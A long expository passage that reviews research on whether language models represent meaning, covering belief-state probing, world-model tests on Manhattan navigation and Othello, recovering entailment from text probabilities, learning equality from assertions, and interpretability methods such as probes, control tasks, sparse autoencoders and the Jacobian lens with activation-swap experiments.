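Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six openly available language models without training them further. Shai and one of his earlier co-authors, Paul Riechers, worked on this study, so it isn't an independent replication. The researchers gave each language model 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, and tested 40 hidden Markov models in all, 30 of them newly designed. The language models' predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

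Linear regression recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. These numbers are less impressive than they look because, for most families of machines, regression also did surprisingly well when the letters were independent of each other or depended only on the previous letter. The difference in fit between these sequences and the real ones is more informative, and it was larger for machines where theory predicted a larger difference. In many cases the recovered beliefs also contained more information than the next-token distribution could provide.

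The researchers then changed the states at the last ten positions to match a different belief. In the last third of the layers, this moved the model's predictions towards those that fit the new belief, while inserting a random belief didn't. However, a change in belief usually changes the next-token distribution too, and that change alone could explain the effect. Whether the information beyond the next-token distribution influences predictions further ahead is still unresolved.

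### Testing whether a model merges and separates the right histories

Another approach tests a model's continuations against a known world, without examining its internal states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a street map or a board game. Its tests are based on Myhill-Nerode equivalence, which groups together beginnings that have the same possible endings.

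They first show that legal next moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the state of such a world. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

Their two tests use longer continuations:

- Compression: take two sequences that lead to the same true state. The model passes if it accepts the same continuations after both.
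- Distinction: take two sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after the first sequence and not after the second. Precision is the share of the continuations the model treats as distinguishing that really are.

A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, which was 1% in the main tests.

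The researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi trips between intersections in Manhattan. Some models were trained only on the shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and some on random walks. The researchers also tested two existing models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and one on randomly generated legal games.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
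|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random Othello | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three navigation models suggested a legal next turn almost every time, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from their final-layer states in over 90% of cases. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, but it usually failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent. Two states can therefore both contain the correct location and still lead to different continuations.

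The random-walk model shows why the length of the continuations matters. It scored 100% on compression when the comparison covered only the next turn, but 50% when it covered longer continuations.

The compression test is strict. A pair of sequences fails if even one of 30 continuations sampled after one sequence contains a turn whose probability falls below the threshold after the other, so some failures could be near misses. But the scores did correspond to a practical weakness. When the researchers replaced 10% of the turns with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, the model trained on shortest routes completed only 6% of its trips. The model trained on random walks was far more robust.

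The score of zero for championship Othello is harder to interpret. Two sequences of moves can lead to the same board but suggest players of different strength or style. A good predictor of real games should then give different probabilities to the next moves, and some legal moves are so bad that a champion would hardly ever make them. The test counts these differences as errors because it defines the state by the board alone. The randomly generated games have no players to infer, so only the board matters. However, the championship model also played illegal moves in most games once the researchers replaced 10% of its moves with other legal ones, so differences between players can't be the whole explanation.

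The researchers also gave logic puzzles to eight general-purpose language models, including GPT-4. Three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" rule out some of the six possible arrangements. The true state is the set of arrangements that remain, just as a proposition can be understood as a set of possible worlds. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3" leave the same single arrangement, so they have the same truth conditions within the puzzle.

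GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements allowed only one arrangement. But when the researchers gave it two sets of statements that allowed the same arrangements and asked which further statements were possible, it gave consistent answers in only 21% of cases. The other models scored between 8% and 53%. These scores may not carry over to current models, because all the models tested are now old. They also may not carry over to the continuation distributions, because the researchers judged the models by their written answers instead of their probabilities.

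## Can truth conditions be recovered from the probabilities of text?

A language model's probabilities don't directly show which texts are consistent. In 2022, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen argued that if writers choose their sentences according to a known rule, it may be possible to infer the entailments between sentences from the probabilities of texts. This would also show which sentences have the same truth conditions, since those sentences entail each other.

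### Speakers who pick true sentences at random

The simplest speaker in their theory is in one possible world and has a fixed stock of sentences, each true or false in that world. The speaker picks true sentences at random, one after another, until it picks an end marker, which counts as true in every world. An observer knows how often each text occurs across all speakers, but not which world any of them is in.

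Let *p*(*xy*) be the probability that a text begins with sentence *x* followed by sentence *y*. The theorem is that

*x* entails *y* exactly when *p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*)

For the proof, let P(*w*) be the probability of world *w*, and *n*(*w*) the number of sentences true in it, including the end marker. A speaker in *w* says *x* and then *y* with probability 1/*n*(*w*)² if both are true, and never otherwise. Therefore

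*p*(*xy*) = the sum of P(*w*)/*n*(*w*)² over all worlds where *x* and *y* are both true

*p*(*xx*) = the sum of P(*w*)/*n*(*w*)² over all worlds where *x* is true

The second sum contains every term of the first, plus a term for each world where *x* is true and *y* is false. If every world has a positive probability, these extra terms are positive. The sums are then equal only when there is no such world, which is what it means for *x* to entail *y*.

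For example, suppose there are four equally likely worlds, in which John has zero, one, two or three cats. The sentences are "John has at least one cat" (A), "at least two" (B) and "at least three" (C), plus the end marker.

| Cats | What the speaker can pick | Contribution to the probability of two sentences that are true there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | end marker | none |
| 1 | A, end marker | ¼ × (½)² ≈ 0.063 |
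| 2 | A, B, end marker | ¼ × (⅓)² ≈ 0.028 |
| 3 | A, B, C, end marker | ¼ × (¼)² ≈ 0.016 |

B is true only in the last two worlds, and so is the combination of B and A. Both *p*(BB) and *p*(BA) are therefore about 0.043, so B entails A. *p*(AB) is also about 0.043, but *p*(AA) is about 0.106 because it includes the world with one cat, so A doesn't entail B.

For this speaker, having the same continuations and having the same truth conditions are equivalent. If *x* and *y* are true in the same worlds, each gives an observer the same information about which world the speaker is in, so the same continuations follow with the same probabilities. For the converse, let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability of *y* after *x*. By the proof above, *p*(*y* | *x*) is at most *p*(*x* | *x*), and the two are equal only if *x* entails *y*. If *x* and *y* have the same continuations, then

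*p*(*x* | *x*) = *p*(*x* | *y*) ≤ *p*(*y* | *y*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ *p*(*x* | *x*)

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four probabilities are equal and the sentences entail each other.

### Speakers who balance information against length

Real people rarely say the same true sentence twice in a row. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers try to be truthful and informative without saying more than they need to. The second theorem is about speakers who follow this advice. After saying *x* in world *w*, such a speaker says *y* with a probability proportional to

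exp(α × information − cost)

The information is how much *y* would add to a listener's knowledge of *w* after they have heard *x*. It is zero if *x* already entails *y*, and negative if *y* is misleading. Longer sentences have a higher cost, and the constant α sets how much the speaker values information. After "I have two cats", this speaker avoids "I don't have a cat" because it is false and "I have a cat" because it is redundant, but may well say "One is orange".

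The test for entailment now compares how often the speaker says *y* with how often the speaker stops:

score = ln [ *p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x* end) ] − ln [ *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y* end) ]

If *x* entails *y*, the score is zero. Neither *y* nor the end marker adds information after *x*, so only their costs matter, and the same is true after *y*. Suppose the cost of *y* is 3 higher than the cost of stopping. The speaker then says *y* about 0.05 times as often as they stop (*e*⁻³), whether the previous sentence was *x* or *y*, so the two logarithms are equal and cancel. If *y* were informative after *x* and the speaker said it half as often as they stopped, the score would be ln(0.5/0.05), about 2.3.

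A score of zero doesn't guarantee entailment, however. According to an erratum to the 2022 paper, two sentences that nearly contradict each other can also score zero. As a simplified example, suppose ten worlds are still possible after *x*, and *y* is true in only one of them. In that world the speaker is ten times as likely to say *y* as to say a redundant sentence, and in the other nine the speaker never says *y*. The average probability of *y* across the ten worlds is then the same as that of the redundant sentence.

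### How much text the test needs

These theorems assume that the observer knows the exact probabilities. Someone who estimates them by counting needs a lot of text, because any particular pair of sentences is rare. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen calculate that, for sentences of *k* words, about 1,280 × 21ᵏ⁺¹ training sentences are enough to get within 1 of the true score with 90% probability. The 21 comes from an estimate that predicting the next word of English is about as hard as guessing among 20 equally likely words.

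For sentences of four words, this is on the order of 10¹⁰ training sentences, about as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. For ten words it is more than 10¹⁷, roughly ten million times as many. Under the assumptions, this much text is enough, and less might be too. But an error of 1 is large, since ln *p*(AA) and ln *p*(AB) differ by only 0.89 in the cats example.

A language model can do better than counting because it generalizes to sentences that never occurred in its training text. One simulation used three worlds and seven possible utterances. A simple model that predicted each utterance from the previous two was better than raw counts at distinguishing entailed pairs from others. English is harder, partly because the score depends on *p*(*yy*), the probability of an immediate repetition. Repetitions are so rare that a model can estimate their probability badly with almost no effect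 on its training loss.

### The test on real language models

In 2024, Merrill and colleagues applied the score to twelve language models. They used the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2, OPT, Llama 1, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, which range from 117 million to 70 billion parameters. They took between 2,490 and 392,702 sentence pairs from each of four collections built by crowd workers (RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI). They also generated pairs from templates to test particular constructions.

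The researchers measured performance as the probability, on a scale from 0 to 100, that the test ranks a random entailed pair above a random pair without entailment. Guessing gives 50. With Llama 2 70B, the test did better than chance on all four crowd-worker collections, and better than a baseline that used only sentence length, but only when the researchers reversed the sign. According to the theory, entailed pairs should have lower scores than other pairs, but in these collections they had higher ones.

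The templates gave mixed results:

| Construction | First sentence | Entailed | Not entailed | Sign that worked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" and "or" | I saw James | I saw James or Olivia | I saw James and Olivia | original |
| Numbers | At least two of the crops failed | At least one of the crops failed | At least three of the crops failed | mostly original |
| Quantifiers | All of the crops failed | Some of the crops failed | None of the crops failed | reversed |
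| Passives | Olivia saw Mia | Mia was seen | Olivia was seen | reversed |
| Indirect objects | Liam baked Noah a cake | Liam baked a cake | Liam baked Noah | reversed |

The quantifier result is weak evidence of a reversal, since "None of the crops failed" contradicts the first sentence and should be improbable on any theory. The same problem could have affected the larger collections, where pairs without entailment include contradictions. But the researchers repeated their analyses without the contradictions and got broadly similar results.

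On the crowd-worker collections, models that were better at predicting web text also did better on the reversed test. The performance of a 12-billion-parameter model called Pythia rose sharply on three of the collections after about one billion tokens of training.

To check that the reversal wasn't an accident of the formula, they used logistic regression on labelled pairs to fit the weights of the four log probabilities in the score. The weights for *p*(*xy*) and *p*(*x* end) were about equal in size and opposite in sign, and their signs matched the reversed test. The weights for *p*(*yy*) and *p*(*y* end) were mostly smaller. Transformers tend to copy recent text, so they may overestimate the probability of repetitions, and smaller weights would compensate for this.

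### Redundancy in ordinary writing

Because the sign was reversed, the researchers checked how often people write sentences that the preceding text already entails. They used two automatic classifiers to find six-sentence passages in which the first five sentences entail the sixth, kept the passages on which both classifiers agreed, and removed mistakes by hand. The share of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles, with restaurant reviews and other sources in between.

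A Gricean speaker should write far fewer entailed sentences than people do. The researchers assume that a speaker who writes such a redundant sentence could always have written an equally long one carrying 10 nats of information instead (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The redundant sentence is then at most *e*⁻¹⁰ times as likely as the alternative. They round this to about 1 in 100,000, though *e*⁻¹⁰ is closer to 1 in 22,000. With the corrected figure, people produced entailed sentences about 50 to 400 times as often as the theory allows. This gap is smaller than the "several orders of magnitude" the researchers claim, but still large enough to rule out the idea that people always avoid redundancy.

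About 44% of the entailed sentences repeated something already said. For example, one reviewer, annoyed at finding a lemon in a beer, added that it was a lemon and not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. In one case, a review listed faults in a restaurant's oysters and ended by calling them disappointing. In another, a Wikipedia article ruled out other classifications of an extinct animal before concluding that it was probably an edaphosaur.

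Speakers could have reason to repeat themselves if listeners sometimes miss a sentence. The researchers derived a version of the test for speakers who allow for this, which repeats *x* several times before *y* so that the listener has almost certainly understood *x*. If missed sentences had caused the reversal, this version should have worked with the original sign, but it also worked better with the sign reversed. It was more accurate than the first version, but adding blank tokens instead of repetitions helped about as much. The extra tokens probably helped by giving the model more computation steps.

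Conclusions are a better candidate. If *x* explains *y*, a listener needs less effort to understand *y* after *x*. Let Δ(*x*, *y*) be the reduction in the cost of *y* that comes from saying *x* first. For speakers who take this into account, the score becomes

score = original score + Δ(*x*, *y*) − Δ(*y*, *y*)

A premise that entails a conclusion often explains it too, so if the second term is large enough, entailed pairs score higher than other pairs, as they did in the experiments.

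The account also predicts that unrelated information lowers the score by making the explanation less direct. The researchers tested this by adding sentences such as "James lives in Tokyo" between "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France". The score fell in all the models with around 70 billion parameters but less consistently in smaller ones, and the researchers call this weak evidence.

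The explanation still doesn't predict which sign a new construction will need. The researchers suggest that "I saw James or Olivia" behaves differently because it introduces a new person, Olivia, whom the listener has no reason to expect after "I saw James". That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

### What the reversed test supports

The experiments count against the second theorem's model of speakers. If people balanced information against length as it describes, entailed pairs would score close to zero and informative continuations would score higher. The experiments found the reverse, though systematic errors in the language models' estimates could explain this, as Merrill and colleagues acknowledge.

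They do give some support to the broader claim that entailment affects which sentences occur together. Another theorem from 2022 is a general form of this claim. If every change to the entailments between sentences would change the probability of at least one text, then some rule recovers entailment from the probabilities. The assumption is weak enough to be plausible for real speakers. But the theorem doesn't provide the rule, and there may be no way to compute it.

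The reversed test isn't such a rule either, because the researchers needed labelled pairs to discover that they should reverse the sign. Someone with only raw text wouldn't know which sign to use for "or" and which for passives. Liu and colleagues' method, which guesses the direction of entailment from continuation scores, also depends on how often people state the consequences of what they have said.

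Relatedness alone could be a simpler explanation of the scores. An entailed sentence often has the same subject and many of the same words as the first sentence, whereas an unrelated one may introduce something new, and this could make the entailed sentence more probable. The passives are the best evidence against this explanation. "Mia was seen" and "Olivia was seen" have the same form and each take one name from "Olivia saw Mia", yet the reversed test distinguished them better than chance. This suggests that the models' probabilities depend on who did what to whom, though the models might have learned this from the order of the names.

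The newest of these models date from 2023. Results improved with model quality, which is a reason to expect more recent models to do better. But developers now give most models extensive further training on human or automated feedback, after which their probabilities no longer describe how people write. The researchers caution that the theory may apply less well to such models.

### Learning values from assertions

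Text might reveal equality as well as entailment. Programmers often write assertions, which are statements such as "assert x == 3" that check whether two expressions have the same value. Programmers expect their assertions to hold, so a learner could use them to find out which expressions are equal without running a program. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied the limits of this approach in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*.

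"Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form" (Merrill et al., 2021) considers a learner that has more information than any real text could provide. The learner can query whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, any number of times, and always gets a correct answer. It must then produce a representation of each expression. Given two of these representations and a context, a second program must be able to decide, without making any queries, whether the expressions have the same value in that context.

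This is always possible if every expression has the same value in every context where it can occur, a property called strong transparency. The learner goes through all strings in a fixed order and checks whether each one equals the target expression. It stops at the first match and uses that string's position in the order to represent the target. In arithmetic, for example, the first match for both "2+6" and "4+4" might be "8", so they would get the same number. Two expressions have the same value exactly when their numbers match, so the method sorts expressions into equivalence classes.

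Without strong transparency, recovering truth conditions can be impossible. The proof uses programs that define a function called leq, which checks whether a number *n* is less than a constant M. Each program includes the value of *n* but not the value of M, which could be any whole number or infinity. The learner can ask whether leq() is true for *n* = 10, for *n* = 1,000 and so on.

Suppose M is infinite. Then every answer is yes, and the learner must eventually stop asking and produce a representation. If the largest *n* it asked about was a million, it would have received the same answers and produced the same representation if M were a million and one. But for *n* = two million, leq() is true when M is infinite and false when M is a million and one, so the representation is wrong for one of the two languages. However many questions the learner asks, the same problem arises with a larger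 finite M.

The limit applies to any learner, human or language model, that has access only to these answers. It matters less in practice than in theory, because if a program never uses numbers above a billion, the learner doesn't need to tell an M larger than that from infinity. The limit doesn't contradict the theorems on entailment, because they assume that the observer knows the exact probability of every text and that speakers follow a known rule.

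### Expressions that change value with context

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether real networks can learn from assertions. They built a language of logical formulas from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". They trained two networks on 819 million equations between formulas with the same truth value, such as "(T and F) = (F or F)". One network had the design of GPT-2, and the other had the design of RoBERTa, which learns to fill in missing tokens. T and F never occurred alone on one side of an equation, so the training text never directly gave the value of a formula.

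After training, a probe had to decide from the networks' internal states whether two new formulas had the same value. In another test, the networks had to evaluate single formulas without a probe. The researchers then repeated both tests with a second language, in which the value of some expressions depended on other parts of the formula.

| Network and test | Fixed values | Context-dependent values |
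|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, simple probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-2 design, probe with attention | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-2 design, direct test | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| RoBERTa design, simple probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa design, probe with attention | 63.8% | 49.7% |
| RoBERTa design, direct test | 95.4% | 50.4% |

Chance is 50%, and networks with random weights stayed at that level. The 82.5% is an average over five training runs of the probe. One run failed and scored about 50%, so the other four averaged about 91%. Context-dependence therefore made the task harder but not impossible for the GPT-2 design, while the RoBERTa design failed completely.

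The networks also had to learn the meaning of the equals sign. When the training text contained only equations between independently chosen formulas, the simple probe on the GPT-2 design scored about 50%, even with fixed values. Adding each equation in reverse order made no difference. Adding equations of each formula with itself raised the score to 92.7%, and adding both kinds raised it to 98.8%. The added equations show that equality is reflexive and symmetric, two of the three properties of an equivalence relation.

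English isn't strongly transparent. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus, so swapping one for the other in "Hesperus is a planet" doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. The same swap in "Anna believes that Hesperus is a planet" might affect it, if Anna doesn't know that the two names refer to the same object. Philosophers call this referential opacity. Wu and colleagues proved that it violates strong transparency, and they found little sign that the largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT represented it. Both models are old, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

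Context-dependence is a problem for the entailment theorems too, because they assume each sentence has a single set of worlds regardless of what comes before it. Even "One is orange" doesn't fit this assumption, since it is about a cat only because the previous sentence mentioned cats.

### Relations without subject matter

If the theorems applied to English, someone who knew the exact probability of every text could work out which sentences entail which, group those with the same truth conditions, and order the groups from more to less specific. This is a large part of what a truth-conditional theory is meant to provide.

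But entailments alone don't determine what the sentences are about. If John were as likely to have zero, one, two or three dogs as he is to have that many cats, "John has at least two dogs" would have the same probabilities in a language about dogs as "at least two cats" has in the example above. The learner in the 2021 proof has the same limitation. Its number for "2+6" shows that the expression equals "4+4", but not that the value is eight. A larger collection of text adds many more relations, such as those between "cat" and "purr", but researchers disagree about whether any number of them could connect the words to actual cats.

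The probabilities also don't determine which sentences are true. In the cats example, they are averages over speakers in four different worlds, and they don't indicate how many cats John has. Speakers who all wrongly believe that he has three would produce the same texts with the same probabilities as speakers who know that he has three.

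## How do researchers read meaning from an internal state, and what does a reading prove?

The probabilities a model assigns to texts don't show how it computes them. To find out whether a model represents the fact that John has a cat, researchers have to examine its internal states. Comparing two states is the simplest method and supports the weakest conclusions. Changing a state and checking the output supports stronger conclusions, but it can also mislead.

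### Comparing whole states

Researchers usually compare two states by the cosine of the angle between them. A high cosine shows that the states are similar, but not in what respect. Suppose 90% of each state's squared length comes from a part that records grammar, and 10% from a part that records the topic of the text. If two states have the same grammar part and opposite topic parts, their cosine is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If they have the same topic part and unrelated grammar parts, their cosine is only 0.1.

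Real states may well be this lopsided. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) identified concepts that Anthropic's Claude models can report and reason with. These concepts never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the models' states.

### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe learns to score each possible label with a weighted sum of the numbers in the state plus a constant. High accuracy on new texts shows that the state contains enough information to predict the label, but not that the model has computed the label.

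*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates the problem using a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves. Probes read the contents of each square from the transformer's internal states with an error rate of 1.7%. But a probe could in principle recover the list of moves from the state, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and compute the board itself, even if the transformer doesn't represent the board.

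Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 tags, using the vectors of ELMo, an older network whose vector for a word depends on the sentence. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever that word occurred, so "cat" might always count as a past-tense verb. A probe can get these tags right only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

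| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding the large hidden layer raised the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so the larger probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

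One weakness of control tasks is that the control score depends partly on the state, because the probe has to recognize the word from the state before it can recall the random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it was the worst probe in the comparison, but another test gave the opposite result.

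Researchers still use such controls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a check on high accuracy. The controls have also become more specific. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which states from a model's written reasoning lead to success when researchers patch them in elsewhere. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

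Pimentel and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. A network computes its states from the sentence, so the states can't contain more information about a linguistic property than the sentence does. Under a mild assumption, they contain exactly as much. Injectivity, which means that different texts always produce different states, has the same consequence, even for irrelevant properties such as whether a text's number of letters is prime. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can find, because the aim is to estimate how much information the states contain.

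That advice suits their aim, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which information a model has made easy to use. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, come closer to measuring this by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. The message is shorter when a simple rule fits the labels well than when the probe has to memorize them.

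### Breaking a state into features

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder works without labels. It approximates each state as a sum

state ≈ *a₁f₁* + *a₂f₂* + … + *aₙfₙ*

Each feature *f* is a fixed direction, and each *a* is its strength in the state. Training reduces the error of the approximation while penalizing large strengths, so most strengths are zero in any one state. There can be many more features than the state has dimensions because only a few are active at a time. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

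Researchers are most likely to make mistakes when they name a feature. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, such as "the colored bridge in SF", but a feature for bridges or famous landmarks might do the same. Templeton and colleagues therefore also checked what else activated the feature, and found that only the Golden Gate Bridge produced the strongest activations. Other features are harder to name. One that they labelled "transit infrastructure" responds to trains, ferries and tunnels, but also to wormholes.

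Even a feature with a fitting label may only correlate with what the label names. Beckmann and Queloz point out that any system that compresses its data efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the data.

### Translating a state into words

The unembedding matrix converts the last layer's state into scores for possible next tokens. The logit lens applies the same matrix to states from earlier layers. This works reasonably well near the end of the network but less well further back, where directions in the state don't play the same role as in the last layer.

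Gurnee and colleagues correct for this with what they call the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to the state *h* at one layer and position *t* changes the final state at that position and every later position *t′*. For each layer, they average these effects over positions and 1,000 texts:

*J* = the average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(layer, *t*)

reading = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

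Here *W* is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalization. Suppose a small change in some direction raises the later score of "spider" by 3 in one text, 1 in another and 2 in a third. The average effect is 2, so the lens associates the direction with "spider" even in a text where the model doesn't write the word. The lens gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model produce, now or later.

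When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for its middle layers contained "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order.

The lens is limited as a guide to meaning because it lists single tokens without showing how they fit together. It could give the same list for "Dog bites man" and "Man bites dog", and it may list "cat" for a text that says John has no cat. A concept that no single token names may be missing from the list or split across several tokens.

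Other methods produce whole sentences. Gurnee and colleagues mention three:

- Researchers insert the state into a prompt that asks the model to describe it.
- They train a separate network to answer questions about the state.
- They train one network to describe the state in words and another to reconstruct it from the description.

These methods can express relations between concepts, but they take more compute and may add details that the state doesn't support. Like the Othello probe, a network that answers questions can also recover the text and work out the answer itself instead of reading the answer from the state.

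Accurate reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the state, but the second network may rely on word choices that mean nothing to a human reader. Researchers could test a particular claim by removing it from the description and checking whether the reconstruction gets worse. A more direct test is to change the part of the state that the claim is about and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

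### Changing a state and checking the output

Templeton and colleagues set Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum. The model then answered that it was the bridge when asked about its physical form. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but it is weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use, where it never reaches that value.

Gurnee and colleagues made a smaller change. The Jacobian lens gives each token its own vector. They measured how much of the "spider" vector and how much of the "ant" vector the state contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 legs to 6. In a test with 50 similar questions, these swaps made the expected new answer the most probable in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

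The "ant" vector might work only because it contains some of the answer "6". If so, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the animals took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number.

They also used 90 questions to test whether these vectors account for most of the effect. For each unspoken concept, they built a probe direction without the lens by averaging states from texts that imply the concept. They then split this direction into a combination of at most 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part typically explained only 10 to 15% of the direction's variance.

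| What the researchers swapped | New answer came first |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| Lens part of the probe direction | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe direction | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens part held at its original value | 6% |

A probe direction can therefore consist mostly of material that contributes little to the answer.

The same information in a model's internal state can matter for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages and replaced the vector for each passage's language with the vector for another language. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model called a Spanish passage French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence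 interrupted the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in all these tasks.

A missing reading doesn't prove that the information is missing, either. When the model continued a text whose lines had a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although the lens showed no character counts. The lens showed the counts only when a question required them.

Researchers can also use interventions to test whether a vector can replace a piece of text. Seddik and Fard substitute a vector for written reasoning and measure the KL divergence between the model's later predictions and those it makes with the full text. If leaving the reasoning out gives a divergence of 2 and the vector gives 0.5, the vector recovers 1 − 0.5/2 = 75% of the reasoning's effect. Seddik and Fard also cite audits in which models answered equally well when they bypassed the vectors that supposedly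 held their reasoning.

### What the lens results leave open

Gurnee and colleagues compare the concepts they found to a global workspace, a proposed mechanism that makes information in the brain available for speech and deliberate reasoning. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience and don't claim that models have the full architecture that the theory attributes to the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, commented on the paper at Anthropic's invitation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that the paper was still changing at that stage, partly because of their questions.

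The researchers call the lens an incomplete approximation. They can't interpret some of its readings, and they don't know whether the lack of clear readings in the first third of the network comes from the model itself or from a flaw in the method. They also don't claim that monitoring these readings would reveal every harmful plan, since well-practised behaviour may not depend on the concepts the lens detects.

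Swaps often failed, too. In a broader test, the researchers exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 types of question. For example, they tested whether replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had detected only weakly beforehand, as would be expected if it captures some concepts better than others. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept.

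### When a state represents something

A correlation between a state and a property isn't enough to show that the state represents the property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions:

- Information: the state carries information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform the task in question.
- Misrepresentation: the state can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

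Suppose a linear probe is trained to predict whether John has a cat from a model's states at the end of short stories, and it is correct for 95% of new stories. It may only be detecting the word "cat". Researchers can check this with stories that contain "John has no cat", "John's sister has a cat" or "John's pet purrs when he strokes it". If the probe gets these right and clearly beats a control probe, the first condition is met, and not just in the trivial sense that a state contains everything about its text.

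To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, researchers can take a story in which John has a dog and move the internal state in the probe's direction until the probe's output changes from dog to cat. If the model then writes that John buys cat food, but its answers about his job stay the same, it probably uses the information. A random change of the same size should not have this effect. If the model still writes that John buys dog food, the probe has found information that the model doesn't use here, though it might use it in another task, as with the language of the Spanish passages.

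Testing whether a model misrepresents a story requires a case where the probe's reading contradicts the text. Suppose John gives his cat to his sister halfway through a story, and the probe still reads "John has a cat" at the end. If the model continues the story with John buying cat food, a wrong internal state explains the error. If it continues with his sister buying the food, the probe is more likely to be wrong.

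Someone could still object that the state really means "John has or used to have a cat" and so was never wrong. Answering this objection requires a standard for what the state is supposed to track, and some philosophers look for that standard in the model's training.

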